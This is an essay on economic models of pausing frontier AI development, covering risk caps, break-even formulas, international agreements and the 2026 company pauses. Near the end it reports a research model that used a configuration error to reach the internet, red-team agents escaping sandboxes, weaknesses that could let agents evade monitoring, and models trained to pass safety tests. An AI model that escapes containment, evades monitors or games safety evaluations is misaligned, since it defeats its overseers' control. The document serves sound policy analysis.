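Gan notes that the economist Joshua Gans (2025) also studies how quickly to adopt AI while society learns about its harms. If harms become visible only when people use AI, a delay postpones their discovery as well as the benefits. Faster adoption may then be better, as long as people can withdraw a harmful product. Learning through use is reasonable for biased hiring software or unreliable medical advice, but it is a poor way to learn about a system that might take permanent control, because people might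 have no clear evidence of the danger until the system had done so.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo include both kinds of learning, from advancing the technology and from spending time at a given level. Advancing is risky because nobody can reverse it, while waiting delays benefits that people want sooner. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the pace of development that the regulator changes as it learns more. This rule guarantees the best worst-case outcome, whatever the company privately learns or wants. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would not later want to abandon.

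An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommends a fixed tax on research and development up to a hard limit. When the regulator can learn too, the limit should change with the regulator's beliefs. Other rules that change over time can do very badly in the worst case, in which bad news arrives just slowly enough to keep the company mildly optimistic.

These papers differ mainly in what people can learn during a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman's result favors restraint because people learn more as time passes. If people learn only by using the technology, a pause has no such advantage. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit allows some progress so that people can learn, while making it more likely that they discover a serious danger when they can still stop.

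Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The knowledge gained supports their argument for learning by doing. The lack of harm is a weaker point, because a bad gamble can still turn out well, and the safety of past systems is little evidence that much more capable ones will be safe.

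### A ceiling on risk instead of a fixed pause

A fixed pause sets the length of the delay but leaves the remaining risk uncertain. A risk ceiling limits the risk allowed each month, so the length of the delay depends on how quickly research makes AI safer. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a cap of 1 percent a month for each company, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

In Gan's scenario, a laboratory under a hazard cap develops at full speed until it reaches the cap. It then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the computing power it saves into safety research. Gan sets the cap at a total of 4.92 percent a month for three companies, or about 1.6 percent each. At the safety productivity in his main scenario, this delays development by 12 months. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

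A government worried about a rival catching up may also promise a deadline. In Gan's scenario, no stage of development may come more than 12 months late. He proves that a regulator can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety productivity is above a minimum. The argument has four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Research has to halve it 5.84 times.
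2. If the laboratory used all of its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.94 months at the main scenario's productivity. The whole reduction would take 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.
4. Research can therefore be slower than in the main scenario, but not slower than 17.2/30, or 0.57 times as fast.

If productivity is below 0.57, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule, whatever the order of research and development. At half the main productivity, for instance, the regulator would have to allow a delay of at least 16 months or raise the cap to at least 0.082 a month. The minimum is also optimistic, because it leaves the laboratory no computing power to build the next models.

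Gan then describes a policy that does work if productivity is high enough. The laboratory stops development for 12 months and uses all of its computing power for safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. By that point, development takes only an eighth of its computing power, and the rest continues to go to safety research.

At the main scenario's research productivity, this policy halves the hazard 4.08 times during the first 12 months and 5.80 times during the next 18, for a total of 9.88. It needs only 6.84 halvings, which is one more than in the earlier calculation because each advance adds step hazard, doubling the final hazard. The policy works if research is at least 0.69 times (6.84/9.88) as productive as in the main scenario. If research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive, nobody knows whether some other policy would work.

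At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator knows that productivity is at least as high as in the main scenario, a version with 7.5 months of initial research reduces that loss to 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore let the regulator make the same promises with a much smaller loss to customers.

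The policy also depends on early research remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end of the takeoff, the policy no longer achieves both promised results, even at the main productivity value.

### How a fixed cap responds to the level of risk

Gan tightens the cap when he assumes a lower AI risk. The next table instead keeps the cap at 0.0492 a month and applies his formulas to different levels of risk. The second column assumes the main scenario's productivity.

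| Catastrophe probability at full speed | Hazard first exceeds the cap | Minimum productivity for any rule | Productivity at which Gan's policy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Month 13.1 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 25% | Month 16.5 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 10% | Month 17.6 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 5% | Never | 0.11 | 0.21 |

A fixed cap makes the delay depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be. If the risk is 75 percent, the laboratory has to change course about five months before the end of an 18-month takeoff. If the risk is 10 percent, the laboratory exceeds the cap only in the last two weeks, and at 5 percent it never has to slow down. The regulator does not need to know the risk in advance, as long as somebody can measure the hazard during the takeoff.

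A laboratory that stayed at this cap for 30 months would still reach a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan's policy results in a much lower probability because its hazard stays far below the cap for most of that time. He suggests that a limit on cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly.

### Who could measure the hazard?

Assessors cannot measure the hazard by counting catastrophes, because even three companies that each had a 1 percent chance of causing one every month would probably get through an 18-month takeoff without any. Assessors would have to rely on tests instead. Even if each test run perfectly reproduced a month of real use, a system would need to pass about 300 independent runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that its hazard was below 1 percent a month.

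In practice, assessors would have to combine such tests with judgments about how a system might escape control and how well the company's safeguards would work. They would also need access to the company's unreleased models, because these also add to the hazard. Gan acknowledges that he idealizes this measurement.

Underestimating the hazard is more dangerous than overestimating it. If assessors report twice the true hazard, the laboratory has to halve the hazard one extra time, which takes about three months when all computing power goes to safety. A tenfold overestimate would add about ten months. Assessors can correct such errors as they learn more. If they report only half the true hazard throughout, the probability of catastrophe under Gan's policy rises from 8 percent to about 15 percent, and they may not discover the error in time. This is a reason to set the cap below the risk a government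 would accept, especially if companies can train their models to do well on the assessors' tests.

Rules about computing power are easier to check because a regulator does not have to estimate the hazard. Officials can detect large amounts of computing power and distinguish training a model from serving customers. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, so a company could label some of its capability research as safety research.

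Gan compares the rules across ten versions of the safety technology, which differ in how productive research is, whether early knowledge lasts and whether danger continues after the takeoff. Minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause that moves capability research into safety lowers it by 21 to 68. The effect of a ceiling ranges from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. A ceiling can raise total risk because it slows the laboratory only when its models are already dangerous, and if research is weak, the laboratory then spends many extra months close to the ceiling.

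In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers a regulator who has to choose a fixed rule before knowing which technology is real. For each technology, he measures how far each possible rule falls short of the best rule for that technology, and he picks the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest. This method doesn't require probabilities for the technologies, but the chosen rule can change if the regulator leaves out an important technology.

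## Pauses that rivals ignore, that end early or that never end

The break-even rules in earlier sections assume that a pause stops every developer, that researchers use the time well and that the pause ends on schedule. If a real pause fails to meet any of these conditions, the AI risk must be higher to justify it.

Suppose a government can launch a superintelligence now or pause for a year first. A successful launch is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. The choice depends on these quantities:

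- *p* is the launch risk today, and *s* is the share of it that a year of research should remove.
- *f* is the fraction of that safety gain that actually arrives.
- *c* is the waiting cost, as a share of the value of a successful launch.
- *q* is the chance that the pause lets a less careful rival take the lead, and *d* is how much this adds to the launch risk.
- *z* is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, and *n* is the value of never launching.

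Leaving out products of several small terms, the pause is worthwhile if

(1 − q)fsp > c(1 − p) + qd + z(1 − p − n).

The left side is the fall in launch risk, which counts only if the rival does not take the lead. The right side adds up the waiting cost, the extra danger from the rival and the loss from never launching. Solving for *p* gives the break-even level:

p > [c + qd + z(1 − n)] / [(1 − q)fs + c + z].

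If nothing goes wrong, *f* is 1 and *q* and *z* are zero. That leaves c/(c + s), which has the same form as Binder's rule.

The next table shows an example in which a year of research is expected to remove 10 percent of the launch risk. The chances of failure are illustrative, since nobody has estimated them. The column for present people uses the current death rate and Bostrom's lifespans, so *c* is 0.69 percent and *n* is about 3 percent. The column for humanity's survival uses Binder's background risk of 0.1 percent a year. It counts a permanent halt as a total loss because the background risk eventually kills everyone in his model.

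| What goes wrong | Break-even level for present people | Break-even level for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Only half of the safety gain arrives | 12% | 2.0% |
| 10% chance that a rival takes the lead and adds 5 points of risk | 12% | 6.6% |
| 1% chance that the pause becomes permanent | 14% | 9.9% |
| All three | 35% | 29% |

If only present people count, each problem roughly doubles the break-even level of risk, and all three together raise it more than fivefold. The effect is even larger if the goal is humanity's survival, because waiting otherwise does so little harm by that measure. A 1 percent chance of a permanent halt is as bad as ten years of background risk. With all three problems, the break-even levels are similar on both views, so people who disagree about future generations may still agree about a badly designed pause.

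A pause that ends early changes much less. If it lasts six months instead of a year, it produces about half the safety gain and about half the loss from waiting, so the break-even level stays the same. An early end does more harm if the pause has already strengthened a rival, because there is less research to offset the rival's gain.

A rival can also make a pause counterproductive at every level of risk. This happens if the rival's launch risk is always 1.5 times the leader's and the other illustrative numbers stay the same. A 10 percent chance that the rival takes the lead then raises the launch risk by 5 percent of its original level, while research lowers it by only 4.5 percent. On average, the pause makes a launch slightly more dangerous, whether the risk starts at 1 or 50 percent.

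A pause that never ends, by contrast, becomes less harmful as the launch risk rises. If *p* is above 1 − *n*, it does some good, because never launching is then better than launching now.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. Most of them change one of the terms in the condition above.

| Effect | Examples from Bostrom's list |
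|---|---|
| Smaller safety gain (*f*) | The pause comes too early, and people are less willing to pause again. Compliance work crowds out real research. Warnings go unheeded, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave them lose credibility. Extremism and polarization prevent careful policy. Companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers. Overhang leads to a rush after the pause. |
| More danger from rivals (*q* and *d*) | Work moves underground or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security moves it to the military. Talk of a pause draws attention to AI's strategic importance. Countries cheat on an agreement or accuse each other of cheating. |
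| Higher waiting cost (*c*) | Recession and pessimism increase conflict. People remain exposed for longer to existing AI systems and to other dangers. |
| Permanence (*z*) | A short moratorium turns into a lasting ban, or governments keep extending it. |

One risk does not fit the table. A government might build a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause and become more totalitarian, which would reduce the value of the future even if the eventual launch succeeded.

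Bostrom explains how a pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. People tend to shrink from a risk when the moment comes, so they may postpone the launch each time the date arrives. The people in charge may also always be fairly young and healthy, so waiting would serve their own interest. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless a single company or an international body controlled the decision.

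Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail but does not say how likely each one is. Some of the harms come from campaigning for a pause and could occur even if no pause followed. He also says that an unsuccessful campaign could do some good if it led governments and companies to fund more safety research as an acceptable alternative.

### Three forms of pause

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, so *z* is close to zero. If the case for caution is clear, the competitor might agree to pause too. But the pause can last only as long as the lead, which Bostrom currently puts at a few months at most, and it is unclear which developer is ahead.

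A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to continue after it has served its purpose. Bostrom thinks this risk depends partly on how the moratorium came about, because officials who impose one for practical reasons can lift it more easily than politicians who came to power through widespread hostility to AI. A moratorium in one country also lets foreign developers continue, and a military exemption would let some domestic ones continue too.

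An international prohibition with effective verification could cover military projects and foreign rivals, which reduces *q*. It also has the highest *z*, because development could not continue in any country. Without strict enforcement, the work would go on in the least cooperative countries or in secret. Bostrom is more positive about a limited version. If American and Chinese projects were evenly matched, either would fall behind by stopping alone, but both governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centers were idle.

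### The case for conditional pauses

Supporters of a pause dispute several of these terms. People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's view that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever built it, have little reason to worry that a rival would be less careful, so for them *d* is close to zero. But a rival that keeps working can still prevent the safety gain, so they need a pause that covers everyone.

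Others think a permanent halt would be a smaller loss than Bostrom suggests. In an online debate about pausing, one participant argued that humanity could keep progressing through other technologies, such as enhancing humans or emulating human brains on computers. If never launching were worth half as much as a successful launch, a 1 percent chance that the pause becomes permanent would raise the break-even level for humanity's survival to about 5 percent, instead of 10.

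The same participant preferred a conditional pause to one that starts at once. Developers would continue until a model passed a danger threshold in standard tests. One possible threshold is the ability to complete most of the steps needed to copy itself and operate without human help. Development would then stop until the company had shown that the danger would not materialize. The argument has several parts:

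- As in Bostrom's late pause, researchers would have stronger models to study.
- Evidence of danger would make governments and companies more willing to stop, so the pause might last longer.
- More people would support it, because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing.
- Overhang and racing would be smaller problems, because the pause would come later and have wider support.

In the break-even condition, this should raise *f* and lower *q*. It may also make a permanent pause less harmful, because a pause that lasts until a system is safe becomes permanent mainly if the system stays dangerous, which is when launching it would be worst. The exception is a safe system whose developer cannot prove that it is safe. Bostrom agrees that safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but doubts that regulators could write sensible criteria precisely enough.

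A conditional pause is also harder to explain and easier for companies to manipulate, and the tests could miss the moment when a model becomes dangerous. Its supporter would set the threshold low to reduce that last risk. Another participant objected that politics is too slow for this approach. Nuclear arms control talks take years to begin and three or four more to produce a treaty, so governments that wait for a dangerous model before negotiating will probably be too late. This is a good reason to negotiate early, but governments could use those early talks to agree on the tests and inspections that would trigger a later pause.

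### Why an agreement between countries may not last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long two rival countries can sustain a joint pause. He extends the takeoff scenario from his other work to a leading country and a rival six months behind. The rival advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the rival catches up in

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

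months, where *G* is the capability gap, *a* is the speed of the rival's own research and *δ* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. This simple version assumes constant speeds. As the rival gets closer, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research. This is why the rival in Gan's scenario needs a year to catch up, although it is only six months behind. He infers that copying provides 81 percent of its progress at the start.

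So the leader can pause alone for at most a year. The next table gives the worldwide probability of catastrophe when countries continue safety research during the pause. The last two columns differ in what they assume happens after one country completes the takeoff.

| Policy | First country to finish ends the danger everywhere | Rival's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
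| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A joint pause of 12 months leaves a 27 percent risk, barely below the 29 percent the leader can achieve alone. An agreement helps mainly because it can last longer. But most of the benefit disappears if the rival's systems remain dangerous after the leader has finished, because Gan assumes that the rival's safety research is only half as fast as the leader's. A domestic risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own systems but raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late and the rival catches up when both have their most dangerous models.

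An agreement has to make cheating unattractive. In Gan's example, each country values a joint pause at 2.5, a secret advance that goes unanswered at 3.2 and a race at 1.0. If its rival advances and it does nothing, it gets 0.6. Inspectors may discover a secret program, and the other country then restarts its own development. The length of the agreement follows in four steps:

1. Successful cheating is worth 2.2 more than a race, while honoring the agreement is worth 1.5 more. Cheating therefore does not pay if inspectors have at least a 32 percent chance of finding it in time.
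2. To reach that chance, the monthly rate of discovery times the number of months available must be at least 0.383.
3. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At Gan's assumed cost, this buys a discovery rate of at most 0.0556 a month.
4. The countries therefore need at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months, to discover and answer a secret advance.

A rival that starts a secret program at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. Because computing power keeps growing, a program that starts later catches up faster, in 8.6 months if it starts after one year of the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The catch-up time falls below the required minimum of 6.9 months in month 18.9. From then on, monitoring strict enough to prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, even though the capability gap has not changed.

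| Version of the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The rival has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |
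| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The slower takeoff makes almost no difference to the agreement, because Gan still assumes that the rival starts six months behind and needs a year to catch up. But it makes the pause less effective, so a joint pause of 36 months leaves a 10.3 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent in the main version. Most of the remaining danger comes from the rival, and the total would fall to 1.5 percent if the rival matched the leader's safety research.

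A higher AI risk gives countries more to gain from an agreement, but it can also make the threat that enforces the agreement less believable. The results above use milder risks that Gan chose for the game. When he uses the scenario's own 80 percent risk for a race, the leader would rather let the rival cheat than restart, so its threat to restart is not believable. A race becomes safe enough to make the threat believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the takeoff at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperation that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

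These dates are not forecasts, because Gan made up the values that countries place on each outcome and on monitoring. He also counts cheating as a success once the rival passes the leader's paused system. In his scenario, the leader would still complete the takeoff first, so the rival wins only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. On the other hand, the weakest monitoring that prevents cheating would still miss 68 percent of attempts, and he leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that inspections might expose.

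The general point about growing computing power is more convincing than the dates. That growth is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the pause lasts five years. The countries could make monitoring cheaper, tighten inspections over time or agree to restart earlier. They could also limit the growth of computing power, which would stop the catch-up time from shrinking.

### The pauses of 2026

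The pauses that AI companies carried out in 2026 were much shorter and narrower. OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its training in August, and Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments.

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, suspending training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, on October 1 the company resumed internal use of the frontier models and reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for successful behavior.

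During the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, restricted its networks and improved its monitoring. It says the agents found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

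Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

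The halt shows that a company can find and repair serious security problems in less than two weeks. Most of that work makes it safer to keep and study powerful models, which lowers the danger during a pause. The halt provides much less evidence about the launch risk, because a model that cannot escape from a test environment may still be dangerous once its developer releases it. Nobody measured either risk before and after the halt, so it provides no estimate of the safety rate.

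Anthropic later announced a delay that no incident had prompted. Its head, Dario Amodei, said on November 30 that the company would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from large amounts of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun to train sensitive models on isolated computers.

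This resembles the kind of pause that Gan finds most effective, in which resources move from capability research to safety. But smaller research projects continued at Anthropic, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the delay, so the next model may arrive less than six weeks late. He also said the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. The pause is therefore partly conditional, and Anthropic itself decides whether the condition is met.

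A six-week delay needs only a small safety gain to be worthwhile for people alive today. If it postponed the benefits of advanced AI by the full six weeks and the launch risk were 10 percent, research would have to remove about 0.7 percent of that risk to make up for the deaths during the delay. At Binder's rate of safety progress, six weeks would remove about 1.2 percent of it. Half that gain would fall just short. But this calculation leaves out rivals. If another company launches first, Anthropic's delay may neither postpone the benefits nor make the launch safer.

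The evidence about rivals is thin. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, but the report gives no figure. Anthropic's share price rose 16 percent on the day it announced the delay, though a broker also recommended the shares that day and the company joined a major stock index. Neither OpenAI's statement nor Anthropic's share price shows how likely a less careful developer is to take the lead during a longer pause. OpenAI's quick restart is weak evidence about whether a pause would become permanent, because a company under competitive pressure has strong reasons to resume, while a government that has banned development may not.

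### Proposals for a common slowdown

OpenAI and Anthropic both want rules that would bind their competitors. Anthropic introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same report, adds that Amodei wants a legally required waiting period of about 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Regulators could extend this period, and safety work would receive limited exemptions.

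OpenAI proposed a series of capability levels. A company would have to prove that it had reliable safeguards for the next level before moving up, which amounts to a conditional pause at each step. To measure capability, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Laboratories would therefore need to agree on a test before they could apply a common threshold.

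Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12. By early December, they had not agreed on an actual slowdown. Such an agreement among competitors might violate laws against cartels, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A law that required all the companies to slow down would avoid this problem.

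The White House Accord of September 29 contains voluntary commitments to safety practices, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, but it does not require companies to slow development. On December 3, officials met the six companies that signed it and set dates for outside auditors, internal controls and reviews by board committees. None of the milestones reported in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* limits how fast the companies may develop new models.
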